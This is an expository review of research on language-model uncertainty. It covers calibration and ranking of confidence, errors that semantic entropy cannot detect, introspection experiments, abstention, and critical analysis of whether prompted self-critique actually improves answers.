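Research mathematics provides an extreme case of good ranking with bad calibration. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its stated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its estimates still tended to be higher for the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). It solved four of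 the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

If the model had stated 10% for every problem, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would have been 0.5 and its estimates would not have helped in choosing a problem. The AUROC of 0.71 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.1, because there were only nine successes.

### Early evidence that models can rank their answers

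Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. They measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than answers in general, but the model needed some worked examples first. Without them, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, especially on questions with short answers.

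"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also describes models trained to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test that involves finishing a passage of fiction, where it gave nearly every question a low score. Adding the fiction test and other tasks to the training raised its AUROC on that test to 0.85. A confidence signal learned on one kind of question may therefore fail on another, and a developer would need a set of checked answers to notice.

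Semantic entropy needs no such training. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for P(True) and about 0.69 for ordinary entropy over token sequences. However, the method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When some samples gave a full date and others only the year, it counted them as different answers and flagged a correct one.

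Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The term excludes errors that a model learned from bad data and repeats. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford news release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The 0.79 figure covers both kinds of error, so it depends on how common each kind was in these models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters.

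### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between samples. They took each model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only errors that varied, and mixed in the same number of right answers. These are the AUROC scores for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

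| Signal | Errors repeated in every sample | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, combined with a probe on another model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A score of 0.46 is worse than guessing because an error repeated in every sample never looks less certain than a right answer. If every wrong answer in the set has an entropy of 0, each one scores half a point against a right answer that also has an entropy of 0, and nothing against a right answer that varies. If 92% of the right answers never vary, the AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5, or 0.46. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54. The scores slightly above 0.5 suggest that the estimated entropy was not exactly 0 for every repeated error.

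Reversing the signal to flag answers the model is certain about would not help, because it would score only 0.54 on these errors and 0.12 on the ones that vary.

Semantic entropy was bound to perform poorly on these errors, since Tan and colleagues selected them because the sampled answers agreed. More informatively, the other signals also weakened but did not disappear. P(True) stayed above 0.5 in all eight cases, and probes trained and tested on the same question set scored 0.75 to 0.86. So a model's activations contain some information about systematic errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal. Some of these errors may not be fully systematic, though, because the answers might have varied at temperature 1.

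Activations from a second model helped further. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, a probe on the model's own activations scored 0.83, while a probe on the activations of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, given the same answers, scored 0.87. The best mixture of the two that Tan and colleagues found gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

A second model helps because models often differ in what they get wrong. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. This figure is not directly comparable with the one from the study of Colombian law, in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That study counted only questions both models failed and offered a short list of options, while the 9.6% is a share of questions that includes some Llama answered correctly.

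Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples, but on SciQ the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that also holds for newer models, a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones that cannot be detected by checking whether samples agree.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, instead looked for signs of error within a single response. At each step, they measured how abruptly the token probabilities had shifted since the previous step and added the entropy. The highest value in a response predicted wrong answers to school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. Late peaks were more strongly associated with wrong answers than early ones, since an early change of direction leaves room to recover. They tested only small models and describe the signal as diagnostic, not as a means of correction.

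### What recent models state

Users of most commercial models can gauge uncertainty only from the model's stated confidence and from repeated sampling. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been at a certain place on a certain day could answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question.

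Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have received a worse score, 0.143, so its confidence must have been at least somewhat higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that, since one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. Such a score is therefore not necessarily a sign of poor calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues take it as one. But no calibrated model can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was certainly miscalibrated.

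A strong model can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, averaging 98.5. If that confidence had been well calibrated, about two of those answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. Almost all its answers had confidence this high, so a rule to check anything below 90 would have missed nearly all of its mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

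### Whether reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree. One of them, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues), compared six reasoning models with versions that lacked reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence. Better accuracy does not fully explain this advantage. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a higher AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.72 against 0.64).

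The count of 33 may be too high. The published tables give identical figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every test, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out one of them would make the count 27 of 30, which still strongly favours reasoning.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied how much o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned. Where more reasoning raised accuracy, calibration improved too. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and the calibration error fell by 5.5. But on questions a model got wrong at every level of reasoning, more reasoning made it more confident. The calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

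These results are compatible. A model judges its answers better with some reasoning than with none, and further reasoning helps as long as it also corrects answers. After that, it mostly adds arguments for whatever the model has already concluded. The GPT-5 results in *ConfidenceBench* fit this pattern, with Brier scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models also gained confidence faster than accuracy on problems designed to mislead them. This is discouraging for detecting systematic errors, because extra reasoning raises a model's confidence without cause on the very questions it keeps getting wrong.

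The effect of reasoning also depends on how uncertainty is measured. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. With reasoning on, the probability of the answer's tokens became a worse guide to whether the answer was correct in most cases, while agreement across samples became better calibrated in all sixteen comparisons. Token probability probably became less useful for the same reason the answer margin failed in the voting experiments, which is that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model states it, though separate samples can still reason to different answers.

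Mei and colleagues also gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws and rate the original answer again, without changing it. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. A request to reconsider that did not mention flaws slightly worsened calibration on average.

### Training a model to state its confidence

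Ordinary training for reasoning rewards a right answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer and overconfidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1 at full confidence and −0.01 at 10% confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the model maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right, and it cannot do better by choosing an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

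They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The middle row shows what we would see if the model stated nearly 100% confidence for every answer. The penalty removed almost all of the calibration error, but the model still made about as many errors. It had learned to give them lower confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found the same change in another trained model, where most errors became low-confidence errors.

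Calibration may have been easier to learn on HotpotQA because Damani and colleagues had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the prompt often showed that information was missing. The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 with no training. Newer methods train confidence in more detail. *CALIBER* (2026) trains one estimate before the reasoning and another after it, and *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

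### Whether models have access to their own states

A model's stated confidence might come from its internal state or only from features of the question, as when a person guesses that an obscure date will be hard to recall. The difference matters because a model that could inspect its own processing might detect errors that cannot be recognized from the answer alone.

Kadavath and colleagues found limited evidence that language models have self-knowledge. They compared two models of similar ability that had different training data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could answer than which questions the other could answer. This difference would not have appeared if confidence reflected only a question's general difficulty.

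*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether models have access to their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best injection strength and position, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have given the concept away. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

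The detection rate depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters detected 0.3% of injections at first and 39.9% after the prompt explained how introspection in such models might work. False alarms rose by only 0.6%.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results do not establish introspection. In their tests, models could not reliably tell tampering with their activations from unusual material in the prompt, so they may only be detecting that something is odd. On another task meant to show self-knowledge, classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and found that the results were "fairly messy" and that other explanations accounted for much of the apparent ability.

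Even reliable detection of injected concepts might not help with systematic errors. An injection disturbs the model's normal processing, but a wrong date learned in training is part of that processing and may not be unusual in any way.

### Flagging errors without correcting them

The most common use of an uncertainty score is to withhold the least certain answers. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Of its 30 errors, 18 vary from sample to sample and 12 are the same every time. The system withholds the answers with the highest semantic entropy.

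| Answers withheld | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Share of delivered answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 20 (14 wrong, 6 right) | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 40 (18 wrong, 22 right) | 48 | 12 | 80% |

Withholding 20 answers nearly halves the number of wrong answers that reach the user, but it corrects no errors and also withholds six right answers. Withholding another 20 removes the last four errors that vary, along with 16 right answers, so the delivered answers are no more accurate than before. The 12 systematic errors reach the user in both cases.

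A system can withhold a fixed share of its answers if it ranks them well by how likely they are to be right, but it also needs calibrated confidence to decide whether a particular answer is worth giving. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when the chance of being right is above 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was high enough for all 123 of its confident answers to pass this test, but only 83% were right, so giving them would have done more harm than good.

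Abstention is the best-supported response to a flag. Farquhar et al. and Kadavath et al. both found that the answers remaining after abstention were more accurate. However, ffrench-Constant et al. report that an earlier test, AbstentionBench, found that training for reasoning can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

A system can also pass the flagged questions to a person or a stronger model. In the example, someone who answered all 20 withheld questions correctly would raise the total from 70 right answers to 84. If 40 questions were withheld and all were answered correctly, the total would be 88. The studies here recommend this use but did not test it, and its value depends on how accurate the person or stronger model is.

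There is some evidence that searching for information improves accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested whether models could judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and models that could search were right 89.3% of the time. Longer reasoning made the reasoning models more overconfident. Published reports often print the experts' confidence beside the statement, so the models that searched may simply have found the answer. They also searched on every question, so the study did not test a flag that decides when to search.

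Finally, the same model can revise only the flagged answers, which would protect confident right answers from needless changes. But this can't correct errors that weren't flagged. In the example, even a perfect reviser given the 20 flagged answers would repair only 14 of the 30 errors, a recovery rate of 47%. With 40 answers flagged, the rate would be 60%, and none of the repaired errors would be systematic.

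## Before-and-after tests of prompted self-critique

Many systems skip the flagging step and ask the model to review every answer. To test whether this helps, researchers score the model's first answers, prompt it to criticise and revise them, and then score the revised answers. The measured improvement depends heavily on the first prompt, because a poor prompt produces poor answers that are easy to improve.

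### How the loop works

Suppose a school orders 14 boxes of 12 pencils and sends two boxes back, and someone asks a model how many pencils the school keeps. The model multiplies 14 by 12, subtracts 2 and answers 166. A second prompt gives the model the question and this draft and asks for a critique. The model writes that the school returned two boxes, not two pencils, so the draft should have subtracted 24. A third prompt adds the critique and asks for a new answer, and the model correctly answers 144.

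The same prompts can also make a correct answer wrong. If the draft already gives the correct answer of 144, a request to find problems may lead the model to state wrongly that the school ordered 14 boxes and change the answer to 168. The critique may also miss an error because the same model wrote the draft. Model B from the bridge example may find nothing wrong with the year 1913, because that is the answer it gives most often.

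Each round of self-critique adds two calls to the model, one for the critique and one for the revision, so a draft and two rounds take five calls.

### The gains claimed in 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) ran this loop for up to four rounds, with one model writing, critiquing and revising each answer. Worked examples in the critique prompt showed the model how to point to a specific phrase and suggest a concrete change. The paper tested three OpenAI models on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. The results for GPT-4 are below.

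| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The largest gains, such as the 49 points for dialogue, do not measure accuracy. For dialogue, judges compared each draft with its revision and chose the better one, so the two scores add up to 100. If the revisions were no better than the drafts, each would score about 50. A 49-point gain therefore means that judges preferred the revision about three times in four.

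In mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, self-critique raised no model's score by more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with its drafts for 94% of the problems, although about 25% of its drafts were wrong, so at least three quarters of the wrong drafts must have passed its review. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

Madaan and colleagues also tested how much the critique contributed. GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 on acronyms with its first drafts, 48.0 when it rewrote them without a critique, and 56.4 with the full method. Rewriting alone therefore produced a little under half of the gain. In another test, people preferred one refined ChatGPT output to all four ordinary samples. Beating four samples is harder than beating a single draft, but four rounds of Self-Refine can use nine model calls, and the samples all came from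 the original prompt.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed a more structured critique to reduce false statements. The model drafts a response, writes questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions, and then writes a final version that accounts for any inconsistencies.

This method suits answers that consist of separate claims. When asked for politicians born in New York, a model may list someone born elsewhere, yet give the right birthplace when asked about that person alone. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names such lists as one of the few cases where checking is clearly easier than answering. The check can remove an error that the model repeats under one prompt but not another. It cannot help if the model also gives New York as the birthplace when asked directly.

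### Labels, first prompts and computation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced several reported gains to experimental design. Some earlier studies, including one of a method called Reflexion, had used oracle labels to guide the revision, which can keep right answers from being changed to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the labels.

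| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | Two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the labels and fell without them. With the labels, even random guessing would have raised scores. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, has five options per question. A program that replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option would, on average, fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-critique.

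Without labels, GPT-3.5's score on this test dropped to 38.1% after one round. The revision must have overturned about half of the right answers, or more if it also corrected any wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

A weak first prompt can also create an apparent gain. One Self-Refine test had the model write text using a given set of concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require the text to include all of them, but the critique step had the model identify any that were missing. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a version of GPT-3.5. With the original prompt, the model's text covered 53.0% of the concepts, and self-correction raised this to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to include all the concepts, it covered 81.8% before self-correction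 and 75.1% after.

Self-critique also uses more computation than a single response, and using that computation to draw several ordinary samples might work as well. Huang and colleagues tested this alternative against debate, in which several copies of a model read and respond to one another's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one response, 83.0% with a debate that used nine responses, and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine responses. They did not compare a single model's self-critique with a majority vote over the same number of responses, so this result applies to self-critique only by analogy.

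Kamoi and colleagues found the same weaknesses across the wider literature up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model could give with the information it has when revising. In Self-Refine, they found that some of the worked examples for the first draft were mislabeled, while the revision prompts were sound. They concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that a model could correct itself on general tasks using its own prompted feedback.

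They also required negative results to come from tests with good critique prompts. Most studies of intrinsic self-correction, including Huang's, had used simple prompts. The evidence up to 2024 therefore showed that the reported gains were unreliable, but it did not rule out success with a better prompt or a newer model.

### Results from 29 open models

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted on a larger scale how many wrong answers models corrected and how many right answers they spoiled. Each model answered a question, was shown its answer and told to check it, and answered again. The study covers 82 combinations of 29 open models and three tests. The tests are GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and Corr2Cause (judging whether stated correlations support a causal claim).

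| Test | Combinations | Revision lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 |

Many of these changes were small. On BoolQ, 12 of the 20 losses were under one percentage point. But Devstral-2, a model with 123 billion parameters, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so a formatting failure may explain part of the drop.

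The gains on Corr2Cause also need careful interpretation, because they may not reflect better reasoning about causes. Three models from different families or generations (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) had exactly the same initial accuracy, 84.77%, probably because about 85% of the questions have the same answer and these models always gave it. No model scored above 85.3% before or after revision. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gain in the study, from 56.1% to 83.7%, but it may only have started giving the common answer more often.

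The recovery rate is not enough to judge a revision. For example, two Llama models each repaired 35% of their wrong answers, but on different tests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 (17.4%) | 2,921 of 3,270 (89.3%) |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
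| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model had a much lower harm rate but still lost accuracy, because it started with over eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. By the accuracy-change formula, its recovery rate had to be at least 8.4 times its harm rate to avoid losing accuracy, but it was only 6.4 times as high.

The 70B model's revisions were slightly worse than drawing the answers again. The questions were yes-or-no, so switching a wrong answer always made it right. The model changed 159 answers from right to wrong and 122 from wrong to right, whereas a pure redraw would move about as many in each direction. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. The model switched 35% of its wrong answers and only about 5% of its right ones, but this doesn't show that it can tell good answers from bad, because a pure redraw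 also changes a larger share of the wrong answers when most answers are right.

### Whether the largest mathematics gain reflects a weak first pass

Llama-3.1-8B's gain on GSM8K is far too large to come from simply sampling a second answer. The model corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones. But it started at 17.4%, far below the score Meta has published for this model on the same test. Other models in the study also started surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-72B solved 40.9% of the problems before self-critique, while GPT-3.5 had solved 75.9% in Huang's test three years earlier.

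Many models probably started low because they had little room to work out the answer. Zhang's prompts differed between models, and some asked directly for a final answer. In one run that Zhang describes in detail, the model could write at most 256 tokens. Models trained for reasoning wrote out some working first, and most of them started much higher. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, started at 72.3%.

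The second prompt for arithmetic told models to act as a verifier and look for a concrete contradiction, which may have given Llama-3.1-8B another chance to do the calculation. After revision, the model solved 43% of the problems, still well below its published score. Letting it show its working the first time would probably help more.

However, a low starting score does not guarantee a gain. Gemma-3-12b started at 17.8%, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B, but fell to 5.8%. Qwen2.5-7B went from 21.7% to 20.9%. The second prompt helped the Llama model but not the other two, and the experiment cannot show whether the cause was a useful critique, extra working or a better answer format.

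### The wording of the request

Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried more neutral wordings on 200 questions from each of two tests, using GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, an older open model from Meta. The table shows accuracy after one round.

| Request | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonsenseQA | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, CommonsenseQA |
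|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 91.5% | 84.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| Assume the answer may be right or wrong, and report serious problems | 88.0% | 81.5% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Decide whether the answer is right, and find the problems if it is wrong | 90.0% | 74.5% | 46.5% | 26.0% |
| Verify the answer and explain | 91.0% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 24.0% |

No wording raised accuracy, but some lowered it much more than others. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to verify its mathematics left it with one fewer correct answer out of 200, which could easily be chance. The same wording did the least harm to Llama-2's mathematics and the most harm to its answers on everyday knowledge, so a prompt that is safe on one task may not be on another.

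Zhang tested wording more systematically on BoolQ, applying five instructions to the same first answers from eleven models. The neutral instruction was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and the remaining two pressed it to switch.

All five prompts lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. Prompts that pressed the model harder to switch corrected more wrong answers but spoiled even more right ones. This is consistent with the wording mainly affecting how readily the model changes its answers, without making it better at choosing which ones to change. The differences between the prompts are uncertain because Zhang gives no error margins and tested the prompts only on yes-or-no questions.

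### The format of the answer

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Six models had up to five chances to review their previous responses. On open-ended questions, the models often changed their answers. The early changes fixed many errors, but later rounds replaced a growing number of right answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the models mostly kept their first answer, right or wrong. In both formats, accuracy changed little after the first round or two.

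Part of the contrast may come from the scoring. A simple text comparison scored the multiple-choice answers, while other language models judged the open-ended ones. If the model only rewords an answer and the judge scores it differently, that counts as a change even though the content is the same.

Multiple choice does not always make answers stable. In Huang's test, GPT-3.5 overturned at least half of its right answers on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice, but changed only about a quarter of its answers on GSM8K, which has no options. Huang told the model to find problems, while Rahmani only asked for a review. The prompt's wording and the plausibility of the other options probably matter as much as the format.

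The format of the review can prevent any revision. For some mathematics runs, Zhang told the model to write KEEP or CHANGE and then applied that decision. OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after the review. The model wrote KEEP for 869 answers, and the program kept the first answer by default for another 432. Accuracy stayed the same because no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, not because corrections offset new errors.

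Length limits also make some of these tests hard to interpret. On GSM8K, the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and replaced 31 correct answers with wrong ones, about what sampling new answers would give. But 650 of its 1,319 first attempts and 546 of its second attempts ran out of tokens before the reasoning ended, and the model then received a short prompt for the answer. Because the experiment compared many unfinished attempts with one another, it provides little evidence of how the model would revise a completed solution.

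### Gates that decide when to revise

If revision helps some answers and harms others, a program might learn to request it only when it is likely to help. Zhang trained such programs, called gates, to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a second. A gate uses features such as the model's token probabilities, the response length and whether the answer has the right format. It learns from questions with known answers whether each feature is associated with corrections or with new errors.

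| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The gate helped most for Qwen2.5-7B, shown in the first row. Revising every answer lowered that model's score by 8.5 points, while the gate accepted 276 repairs and only 106 harmful changes. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from the revision, and the gate added 0.6 points. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained from revision, but none of that gain remained when the gate was used.

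Across the study, the median improvement over the first answers was only 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K. The gate beat both simple policies (always keeping the first answer and always revising) in 19 of 25 BoolQ runs, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also had a selector choose one of the three policies for each model and test, and in 10 of the 82 combinations the chosen policy scored below the first answers.

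Even these figures may be too favourable. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that every gate was tested on questions not used to design it. Some earlier versions of the program chose their cut-off on the same questions they used for validation. As with the sampler settings, the best of many cut-offs will look better than it is, and this alone could produce a median gain of a few tenths of a point.

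A gate also needs checked answers for each model and task. BoolQ has 9,427 labelled training questions, but a developer with a new task may have none. The labels add outside information about which answers tend to be wrong, so a gate's gain does not come purely from the model correcting itself.

### Puzzles with answers that are easy to check

The best recent results for self-critique come from satisfiability puzzles, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x5 is false". The solver has to find values that meet every condition. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list of conditions.

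Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models 234 of these puzzles and several other tests, including 200 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam in multiple-choice form. All the models ran at temperature 0. The table shows how many answers changed in each direction, as a percentage of all the questions.

| Model | Puzzles right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Exam right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
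|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the puzzles, revision corrected many wrong answers and spoiled almost no correct ones. Stav and colleagues report that it removed 65.66% of the initial errors on average. Their published accuracies give an average of about 69% across models, or 57% when all errors are pooled. The average across models is sensitive to Gemini Pro, which made only seven errors and corrected them all.

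The two tests differ clearly when compared with the redraw baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 42 puzzles and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to repair or spoil an answer, the chance that all 42 would be repairs is less than one in a trillion. On the exam, it repaired 22 answers and spoiled 17, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

Haiku's accuracy on the exam rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the revision overturned 17 of its 22 initially right answers, a harm rate of 77%. If its second answers had been unrelated to its first, we would expect it to lose about 19. The review therefore did little more than produce a new set of answers. Mistral Large, DeepSeek and Flash Lite also overturned more than half of their right answers on the exam.

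This kind of redraw can happen even at temperature 0. Asking the same question again would usually give the same answer, but the revision prompt adds a draft and a critique, and any change to the prompt can lead the model to choose a different answer.

DeepSeek and Flash Lite gained 6.5 and 7 points on the exam. Stav and colleagues mark both gains as significant, but the evidence is weaker than for the puzzles. DeepSeek corrected 30 wrong answers and changed 17 right ones to wrong, which gives a McNemar statistic of 3.6, just short of significance.

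The other results were mixed. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, scores rose by 1.4 to 11.7 points on open-ended questions, while changes on multiple-choice questions ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 5.8. In Codenames, a word-association game, Haiku replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time and its score fell. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, Mistral Large never changed a guess on review, yet its score fell from 0.018 to 0.003. That drop can only be variation between runs, so other small changes in these scores may not be effects of self-critique either.

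Stav and colleagues propose that self-correction helps most when answers are easy to check or need a lot of reasoning. They had two other models rate the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard on both qualities. Tasks with higher ratings had larger average gains (the rank correlation was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning). Scores rose 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell 4.3 points on movie recommendation.

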